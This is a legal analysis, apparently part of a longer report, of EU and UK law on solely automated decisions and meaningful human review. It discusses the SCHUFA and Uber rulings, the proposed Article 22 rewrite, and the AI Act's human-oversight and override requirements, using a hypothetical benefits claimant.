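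According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (2024), an employee of the bank had made the final decision. Companies had assumed that such a step kept them outside Article 22. In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that the earlier step of producing the score could itself be the decision. It did not examine how carefully the employee had worked.

Moving the decision to this earlier point made the three conditions easy to meet. The CJEU considered the term "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software had produced the score automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on its score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with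 the person.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal could count as a decision, Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA's scoring, even though the score largely settled the outcome. SCHUFA could also have refused to explain the score to OQ on the ground that it made no automated decisions. The bank might have owed her an explanation, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

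SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The only possible basis the Wiesbaden court could find was a section of Germany's data protection act, but the court doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left the question to the German judges, but said that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition without a valid law.

The result is close to the "predominantly" standard that the legislature had left out. The court avoided openly contradicting the text by treating the score, which was solely automated, as the decision. This is a little artificial, but otherwise any company could have avoided Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else.

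### When one agency scores and another signs

The ruling is about credit, but public authorities also divide the work of scoring people and acting on the scores. Suppose a tax authority calculates a fraud risk score for everyone who claims a housing allowance and sends it to the housing office, where caseworkers stop payments to nearly everyone with a high score. On the CJEU's reasoning, the tax authority is making solely automated decisions, even though the housing office stops the payments. The tax authority would need a law that authorises the scoring itself and provides the required safeguards, and claimants could ask it how it calculated their scores.

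Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to such a system within weeks. The public employment service had planned to use a program that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work, and the grouping would influence the help they received. The data protection authority had banned the program in 2020, and a lower court had lifted the ban because counsellors would have the last word. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and required the lower court to find out how far the counsellors' decisions would in fact depend on the program's estimate.

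The law is less clear when the same authority produces the score and makes the final decision. The CJEU's answer refers to a third party, and the court's concern about explanations hardly applies here because the authority has all the information. Judges could then return to the older question of whether the official's review was real. But it would be strange if claimants had less protection just because the program and the caseworker were in the same office.

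If an authority hires a company only to run the software on its instructions, the company is not a third party and the authority remains responsible for the score. The *SCHUFA* problem arises when the company uses its own data or methods for its own purposes, as a credit agency does.

The ruling should probably not extend to every piece of shared data. The income figure in the Dutch national database records a fact about a person's past and does not predict behaviour, although agencies rely on it almost completely and so in a sense draw strongly on it. If each register entry counted as a decision, most of the state's records would need a special legal basis. The GDPR has separate rules for correcting wrong entries.

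### How strong is "strongly"?

Critics of the judgment complain that nobody knows how much reliance is too much. The CJEU took the word "strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question and did not set a threshold for it. It noted only that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases and so played "a determining role".

High agreement between scores and decisions is also ambiguous evidence that officials rely on the scores. Imagine two benefits offices that each receive 100 files with a high fraud score and refuse 95 of them. In the first office, officials investigate every file and would have refused 94 without seeing the score. In the second, they would have refused only 40. The agreement rate is the same in both offices, but only the second draws strongly on the score in any useful sense. To tell them apart, someone would have to give officials a sample of files without scores and compare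 the refusal rates.

The test also makes one organisation's legal position depend on what another does. A scoring agency may send the same score to two banks, one that follows it blindly and one that treats it as one factor among many. The agency would be making a solely automated decision about the first bank's customer, but perhaps not about the second's. It must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR, yet it may not know how either bank uses its scores.

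This criticism is fair, but a fixed percentage would have been worse. If the limit were 90 percent agreement, a company could stay below it by overriding the score in a few unimportant cases. For public authorities, Parliament can resolve the uncertainty simply by authorising the scoring in law and including the safeguards. A claimant could then obtain an explanation and a review without anyone first having to measure how much caseworkers rely on the score.

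### What the organisation has to explain

People subject to a solely automated decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough, and she wanted to know why.

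The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The agency could not do this by handing over a mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might meet the duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

For Maria, this could be one sentence saying that she would have qualified with an income of 1,650 euros. She would see that the overtime had caused the refusal and know what to say in her objection. Such an explanation works less well when the program lacks a relevant fact, because it can show how different answers would have changed the result but not that the form should have asked another question.

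Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, but the CJEU did not accept that a trade secret automatically defeats the request. The organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. OQ would have been in a stronger position under this rule. The GDPR still lets states restrict the right by law for purposes such as taxation, so German tax authorities may be able to keep their risk criteria secret.

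### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, summarised the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if customers rated the drivers too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

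The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It concluded that Uber had made fully automated decisions in breach of the GDPR and had not told drivers enough about them. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since ended the violations. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

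If the decision survives the appeal, it will also matter to benefits offices. The authority objected even to temporary blocks, because drivers lost income while blocked. An office that automatically suspends someone's benefit while it investigates suspected fraud also takes away income, and would need a law allowing the suspension.

A public authority might not face a comparable fine, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators may fine public authorities. Germany generally does not allow such fines, while the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021 over its handling of childcare benefit data. The *Uber* case also took years and needed an organisation to collect the complaints. An Amsterdam court had examined human review at Uber in a separate case in 2023, but few benefit claimants could afford that kind of litigation.

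### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. One amendment would rewrite Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases that are exceptions today.

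The new wording changes little logically, because forbidding something except in three cases is the same as allowing it only in those cases. But it no longer gives the individual a right, and it presents automation as something the law permits under conditions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 with a more permissive one.

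The Commission also wanted to loosen the exception for contracts. Until now, an organisation has had difficulty showing that an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract if an employee could make it just as well. Under the proposal, the decision could count as necessary "regardless of whether" a person could make it. A company in Uber's position might then argue more easily that it needed automatic blocking to carry out its contracts with drivers, but it would still have to give drivers a way to reach a human and contest the block.

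The data protection authorities replied in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they objected most strongly to another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient can. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

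That definition could have affected Article 22 more than the rewording of the article. Suppose an independent company scores benefit files identified by numbers instead of names, and a ministry later matches the scores to the claimants. If the files were not personal data for the company, the GDPR would not apply to its scoring. This would reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in *SCHUFA*, because the company would owe claimants no explanation and the ministry might be unable to give one.

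The Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected both the new definition and the new structure of Article 22. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the apparent removal of both from the Council's first draft. In April the Council's presidency, held by the country chairing the talks, described its next version in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). It said that several governments had demanded that the text keep the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the individual's right.

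The governments kept part of the change, however. The Council of the EU's draft position of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still included a recital on contracts. The recital says that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also make it, but should choose the least intrusive method if several automated ones work equally well.

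| | Basic rule | Exception for contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Harder to use if a person could make the decision |
| Commission, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions allowed, but only in three cases | Available even if a person could make the decision |
| Council draft, June 2026 | The right remains | Available even if a person could make the decision, according to a recital |

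The governments had planned to agree at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. The governments adopted their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White lists changes on AI training, cookies and incident reporting among the main points and does not mention Article 22. Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until the governments and the Parliament agree, Article 22 remains as it has been since 2018.

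The dispute over contracts makes little difference to most administrative decisions, because authorities use the exception for decisions authorised by law. The negotiators have shown less interest in that exception. The Council of the EU's draft of May 2026 still explicitly guaranteed human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. Under that draft, someone like Maria would still depend on the CJEU's reading of the preamble for her right to reach an official.

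## What must a human reviewer do for the review to count in law?

Maria's caseworker signs the refusal after forty seconds. Unless that check counts in law as a real review, Article 22 of the GDPR applies as if nobody had signed. Even with a real review, an earlier score may already count as the decision, as in *SCHUFA*.

The GDPR does not describe what a real review involves, so the test comes from regulators and a few judgments. The test also matters after the decision. Where a law allows a program to refuse Maria without human involvement, she can ask for human intervention, and a token review would be as useless to her at that stage as before the decision.

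### The regulators' criteria

The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic test in their joint guidelines, finalised in February 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the program's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a person asks for a review after the decision, the reviewer must also consider any information that person adds. South Africa's grant tribunal would fail this test even if its members read the files carefully, because they could not accept new evidence.

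The guidelines devote only a few lines to all this. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives a much fuller account in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which covers the reviewer, the technology, the working process and the organisation's responsibility. The authority consulted on the guidance in March, published the final version in July and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). In the consultation text, it warned against using the guidance as a checklist, since not every point fits every process.

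The Dutch authority goes further than the guidelines on relevant data. It wants reviewers to be free to decide whether facts outside the program matter. If they are not, it writes, the decision may still count as solely automated. A program might flag a payment as fraud because someone misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is secret for their protection. A reviewer can recognise both mistakes, but only if the job includes looking for them. The traffic police in Zhuhai would not meet this standard for meaningful involvement, because they could not change the fine their platform had set.

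This freedom has limits, because the GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, and a request for more documents can itself be a burden. The Dutch authority therefore suggests training reviewers to judge when further questions are worthwhile.

Competence means knowing the subject and having a general idea of how the program reaches its results. The Dutch authority says reviewers without that general idea would have to redo the whole assessment. But a caseworker who reassessed Maria's entire claim from her payslips would review it more thoroughly than one who understood the software and checked only its output. Knowledge of the program matters most when the reviewer relies on part of its work. If one person cannot master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests a team.

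The authority sets no minimum time for a review, because a parking permit needs less thought than a fraud allegation. It considers a review less meaningful when the program has already produced a complete answer, especially one that nobody can explain. A thorough analysis at that stage can still be enough for the review to count.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, instead defines oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, and this definition would make a poor legal test, because an official who studies a file for an hour and agrees with a correct refusal has reviewed the case without improving the decision.

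The EDPS also proposes a presumption that would be more useful in law. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. One of the paper's examples is HART, a program that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the program. Under the presumption, the police would have had to plan for HART's mistakes as if it had made those decisions alone.

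### What evidence would prove a real review?

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with it. An authority that relies on a reviewer therefore has to prove that the review was real, and Maria does not have to prove that it was a sham. The Dutch authority's questions for organisations suggest what that proof could look like:

| Requirement | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
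|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Written power to depart from the output, software that permits it, past cases in which reviewers did so | A job title |
| Competence | Relevant qualifications, and reviewers who can explain when the program tends to be wrong | A certificate of attendance |
| All relevant information | Access to the file and the program's inputs, notes of calls and documents obtained | A screen that shows only a score |
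| Enough time | Time spent on each case, compared with its difficulty and with daily targets | A policy telling staff to take care |
| The reviewer's own assessment | Reasons specific to the case, errors found in tests, trial decisions made before seeing the output | A signature or ticked box |

A caseworker who must clear 120 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has less than four minutes for each. That is long enough to compare Maria's figures with the income limit, but not to ring her and wait for her payslips.

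The Dutch authority suggests counting how often reviewers reject the program's result, as a starting point for further investigation. This figure is harder to interpret because accurate and inaccurate reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly. Reviewers will reverse 2 percent of the refusals if they correct all 20 mistakes, but also if they miss every mistake and reverse 20 correct refusals.

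The authority also suggests slipping deliberately wrong results into the reviewers' work, which it compares to mystery shopping. If the office plants 50 wrong refusals, careful reviewers might find 45 and the others 5. A good test result shows only that the staff can review properly, not that anyone reviewed Maria's claim properly, so a court deciding her case would also need the notes from her file.

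Large authorities may lack even basic records of their automated tools. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the Dutch state secretary for taxation, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that the tax administration was using more than 100 automated tools to select people and businesses for attention. For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria came from general experience or had no documented basis. For some, no person intervened after the selection, or the tax administration did not know whether anyone did.

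Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had earlier advised that authorities could select cases by risk without a specific law, provided they checked for discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals, and the selection had significant consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention. In a memo, the Belastingdienst, the tax administration, acknowledges the regulator's concern that such intervention did not always take place or that the administration could not yet show that it had. The regulator does not require a reviewer for every tool, since some selections have no significant effect on anyone.

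The evidence should also cover reviewers' training. The regulator cites the Austrian case on jobseekers' scores as requiring organisations to train and instruct reviewers not to accept the results uncritically. An authority that never taught its counsellors what the score left out could not defend itself by showing that they were free to disagree with it.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Court rulings in April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola show how much the burden of proof matters. Drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal had sued Uber in the Netherlands after it closed their accounts over suspected fraud, and other drivers had sued Ola. Most wanted to know how the companies' software had treated them. Article 15 of the GDPR would entitle them to that information if the decisions were solely automated.

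Uber replied that people had made the decisions about the accounts. It said its software flagged suspicious activity, but specialists in a risk team in Kraków then investigated by hand, and at least two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nothing showed that they had spoken to the drivers before the decision. Requiring two signatures did not solve the problem, because two people can both follow the same alert. Uber therefore had to explain the reasoning behind the automated decisions. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for not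 doing so adequately.

In the Ola case, the appeal court assessed each of the software's functions separately. Ola calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud, built an earnings profile that it used in allocating rides, and made deductions from drivers' pay. The court treated these as automated decisions that Ola had to explain. A company or authority therefore can't defend what its software does in one part of its operation by showing that staff are careful in another. If a benefits office reviews every refusal but lets a program suspend payments during an investigation, it still has to justify the suspensions.

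Uber lost because it proved too little, so the court did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. A company that documented its process better could satisfy a court even if its reviewers rarely thought for themselves. But the judgments do establish that describing the procedure is not enough if the company cannot say who the reviewers were and what they did.

The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine against Uber also concerned blocked drivers, but Uber has appealed. The 2023 judgments therefore remain the more reliable guide to what a court expects of a reviewer.

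### Air passengers and objective criteria

The CJEU has described the reviewer's task in more detail for police work. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each member state, which searches the data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with profiles the unit has drawn up beforehand. The directive requires a person to review every match individually before the unit passes it on.

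The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of the system. In its June 2022 judgment in case C-817/19, the CJEU noted that at least five in six of the people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on individual review not to be genuine matches. Those people would have come under suspicion for nothing if the unit had simply forwarded the list.

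The court therefore treated the review as essential to the lawfulness of the system. It required member states to adopt clear and precise rules for the reviewers. Each unit must give its staff objective criteria for checking whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated search discriminated. The staff must keep records so that others can verify the review. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must, where appropriate, give preference to the reviewer's.

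The court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention or review. One reason was that such a system may be so opaque that nobody can tell why it produced a match. The reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger would struggle to challenge the result in court.

These rules come from a directive on police use of passenger data, so they do not bind a housing office. But they specify which questions a reviewer should answer, and the guidelines on Article 22 do not. A good review requires authority, competence and time, but without set questions, two reviewers with the same training might treat identical matches differently, and someone who later examined their work would have no standard by which to judge it.

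If the unit reduces objective criteria to a checklist, reviewers will apply them as mechanically as the program did and may miss the same unusual facts. The Dutch authority is right to leave room for facts that nobody listed. For Maria's claim, a suitable criterion would be "establish whether each payment is regular income", with reviewers free to decide how. "Confirm that the amount matches the tax register" would be just as objective, but a reviewer who followed it would confirm the mistake.

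### The UK's new articles

The United Kingdom has put part of the regulators' test into legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation the country kept after Brexit, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report from London's Office of Technology and Innovation, points out that profiling, strictly speaking, comes before the decision. The test therefore also covers the influence of the score the caseworker saw. This partly resembles the CJEU's reasoning in *SCHUFA*, but the test is still about the involvement of the person who makes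 the final decision, and it does not treat the earlier score as a decision in itself.

The larger change is that solely automated decisions no longer need to fit one of three exceptions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* called this a material relaxation during the debates. A benefits authority still needs a legal power to decide the claim and a lawful reason to use the data, but data protection law no longer requires a law that specifically authorises the automation.

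In return, Article 22C requires safeguards when a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Unlike the text of the EU's Article 22, these safeguards expressly cover decisions by public authorities, so Maria would not have to rely on a court's reading of a preamble.

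The rules remain stricter for sensitive data. Under Article 22B, an organisation may use such data in a significant, solely automated decision if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing of personal data that the decision is based on. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest in using the data.

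The act does not say what makes involvement meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the test to recruitment software in *Meaningful human involvement*. The ICO does not count managers and psychologists helping to design a program that scores candidates as, on its own, meaningful involvement in the scores. It also requires involvement for every candidate, including those with low scores. An employer who reads only the 50 best applications, however carefully, has not reviewed the others.

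The same reasoning would apply to a housing office that used a program to refuse low-scoring claims and sent only the higher-scoring ones to caseworkers. No person would have been involved in the refusals, even if the office employed many people.

Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations that treat certain kinds of case as having, or lacking, meaningful human involvement. This could give organisations certainty. It could also let a government declare a brief check sufficient for its own departments, although Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

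### The parliamentary committee's criticism

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the wider legal framework "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee on reviewers: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the program's result.

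The committee's test is demanding, because a caseworker who sees "not eligible" before opening the file cannot easily put that suggestion aside. Taken literally, the test might require reviewers to form an opinion before they see the result, at least in serious cases. The Dutch authority suggests this only as a way to check whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgment.

Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time they have. The officers in Zhuhai could have formed an independent view of the right fine but been unable to impose it.

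The committee had also heard harsher criticism of the 2025 act from Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. She said in November 2025 that it had "decimated" people's protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported. For decisions by public authorities, that overstates the change a little, because people can still reach a human afterwards. But they have lost the requirement that a law specifically allow the automation before the authority uses it.

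The committee's recommendations do not change the law. The government had two months to answer the report of 14 September 2026. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by that deadline.

### When the review is real but the software still drives the result

Suppose Maria's caseworker spends half an hour on her claim, checking that the tax data are Maria's, confirming the 2,550 euros on the March payslip and considering whether any exemption applies. This probably counts as meaningful involvement under any of the tests above. But if the caseworker accepts the program's assumption that every payment in a month is regular income, Maria still receives the wrong refusal, for the same reason as before.

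Under UK law, Maria would have fewer rights against the program than if nobody had looked at her claim. Article 22C covers only solely automated decisions, so the authority would not have to give her the information that the article requires, even though the software had decided the question that mattered. EU law has a similar gap when no earlier score counts as a decision. Under both UK and EU law, she would keep her ordinary right to see her personal data and any right of appeal under benefits law.

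Relaxing the safeguards makes some sense when a competent person has considered the case. But the law treats human involvement as either present or absent, while the influence of software is a matter of degree. A small difference in human involvement can therefore decide whether an authority owes all of the safeguards or none. The rule can also give an authority a reason to add a moderately careful reviewer when explaining the program would be cheaper and more useful.

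Software can influence a decision without recommending an outcome. The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches its policy documents on applicants' home countries, but an official still decides whether to grant asylum. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines such tools under public, human rights and data protection law. In the Home Office's evaluation, 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the evaluators removed them from the trial. Even an official with ample time and full authority could refuse someone because the summary left out the most important answer in the interview.

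### The duty to inquire

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) proposes filling the gap with a much older rule of English public law. (This is not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*.) The rule comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. In 1976 its newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out its predecessor's plan to replace them. The education secretary thought the council could not select the pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to follow the old plan.

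The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock reasoned that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The question here was whether the council was acting unreasonably. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

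Huq argues that this duty also applies when an official relies on AI. If the software materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of this inquiry depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. For example, an authority would need to ask very little about a program that sorts incoming post, but would have to know a good deal about how a fraud score performs if it refuses claims largely because of that score.

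The proposal avoids the abrupt line in data protection law between decisions with and without meaningful human involvement, because the duty applies to an official who decides with the program's help. It can also protect a company, which the UK GDPR does not. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) quotes a 1996 definition of automation bias, in which people use automated cues as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking". The duty closely fits this problem, since an official who lets a recommendation replace the search for information neglects what *Tameside* requires.

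The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making* that a council may struggle in court if it cannot explain the source, relevance or quality of the data behind its decisions.

Courts enforce the duty to inquire only weakly. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, a group that wanted wider consultation on where to rebury King Richard III argued that the government had not inquired enough. The High Court held that the authority decides what to investigate and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further questions would have been sensible. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard, after a 1947 case.

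An authority can meet this standard with quite superficial checks. For example, a program might assess 1,000 housing claims and get only 50 wrong, all of them from people with irregular pay. If the council asks how reliable the program is, the supplier can truthfully answer that it is 95 percent accurate. A careful council would ask which claims the program gets wrong. But a judge might well find that a reasonable council could have been satisfied with the figure, and people with irregular pay would keep losing their allowances.

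Huq cites the administrative lawyer Paul Craig, who doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is sufficient for AI and suggests more searching review when AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a program, the more important it is to have information about the program's reliability, until deciding without that information becomes irrational. In *Balajigari* (2019), a case about migrants whom the Home Office suspected of misstating their earnings, the Court of Appeal similarly said that wider discretion makes it more important for the decision-maker to have the relevant information.

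This answer works best in extreme cases, such as a council that never tested its program. It is less convincing when the authority asked some questions but stopped too early, which is probably the more common failure. Craig's approach would let judges examine whether those questions were good enough.

The Court of Appeal applied stricter review in *Bridges* (2020), a case about facial recognition. South Wales Police used cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and an officer looked at each match before anyone approached the person. The court held that the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data for commercial reasons. The officers' checks did not excuse the police, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. But the court relied on a statutory duty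 to consider equality, which is more specific than the duty in *Tameside* and does not cover every kind of error.

Legal procedure also makes these decisions hard to challenge. Uber had to prove that its reviewers did real work, whereas a claimant who relies on *Tameside* generally has to show that the authority's inquiries were irrational. The claimant may not know that the authority used a program, and normally has at most three months to start the case. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, discusses in a lecture where judicial review is suited to automated decisions and where it is not yet.

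Maria might not need the duty to inquire. Whether overdue overtime counts as "regular" income is a question about the meaning of the statute, and English courts decide such questions without deferring to the authority. The duty matters more for decisions that depend on an official's judgment, such as whether a claimant is credible or a family is at risk. In those cases, a score can influence the result without any error of law. The person affected could challenge the result far more easily if the right to information in Article 22C also covered decisions that software had materially influenced.

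## What does a right to override consist of, and what discourages its use?

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. Suppose Maria's caseworker rings her, hears about the overtime and concludes that the proposed refusal is wrong. The caseworker's options then depend on what the job and the software allow.

The caseworker could ignore the output and assess the claim from the payslips, but no grant will go out unless the software accepts a different result. If the refusal has already reached Maria, the authority has to reverse a decision that is legally in force. If the program is refusing everyone with back pay, somebody has to stop it before the next batch of letters goes out.

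An official may have one of these powers without the others. The Chinese police officers who could not print inspection stickers were free to disagree with their software but could not replace its result. Dutch agencies could withdraw a decision in law while the code for it stayed in the database. Managers or the IT department usually decide whether to stop a system, and they may hesitate because shutting down a benefits system can also stop the payments.

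### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires something close to all four powers for high-risk AI systems, which include many that help authorities decide on benefits, asylum or school places. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what reviewers must be able to do:

| Power | In Maria's case | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The caseworker sets the proposal aside and assesses the claim | Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output |
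| Replace | The caseworker changes "not eligible" to "eligible" | Override the output |
| Reverse | The authority withdraws the refusal it has sent | Reverse the output |
| Stop | A manager halts the program for all claims | Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure |

The match is weakest for reversal, because Article 14 covers the system's output, while national administrative law determines when an authority may withdraw a decision. An authority can usually withdraw a refusal easily, but it cannot easily withdraw a building permit after the owner has laid the foundations, even if the software has a function for doing so.

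When someone stops the system, it must halt "in a safe state". A safe state is easier to picture for a factory machine than for a benefits program. For the program, a sensible reading would be that existing payments continue and new refusals wait for an official.

Article 14 is a rule about product design. It requires the provider (the company or authority that develops the system) to supply it in a form that lets reviewers use these powers "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not entitle Maria to an override or give her caseworker the legal authority to grant her claim.

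Reviewers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the duty should fall on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, because automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload and training, which are largely up to the organisation that uses the system. They also reject the reading that a provider need only include a warning notice, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a caseworker with four minutes per file gains little from a reminder to be careful.

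They also see the opposite risk, that a provider anxious to comply could design the system to express doubt about everything, so that officials start rejecting correct results. The provider would be little affected, but the authority would have to deal with the mistakes, and some claimants would lose benefits that the system had correctly recommended granting.

### Two people for a biometric match

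Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check helps much less if it depends on the first. Suppose each reviewer misses one false match in five. If they work independently, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer simply follows the first one's approval, the pair will still miss about one in five. The court in Amsterdam gave little weight to Uber's two signatures for a similar reason.

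The rule also makes it easy to disagree with the software, because one person can block a match that needs two people's agreement before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two reviewers are deemed disproportionate. Public bodies in these areas are the most likely to use such systems, and a false match can lead them to arrest someone.

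### What the authority using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator. The organisation's power to stop the system is therefore also a duty, but an official who sees only single files may never notice the pattern that triggers it.

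Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for an administrative dispute. In a dispute as long as the one over Robodebt, an authority that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted most of the evidence about how its officials had used the system.

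Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to counter it as far as they control its causes, since "competence" and "support" make little sense otherwise. This reading is plausible, but the article also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, which an authority could cite to defend its daily targets. The Commission may clarify the point, because the amending regulation published by the Council of the EU requires it to issue guidelines on both articles, with particular attention to the needs of local authorities, among others.

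### Later dates and limited coverage

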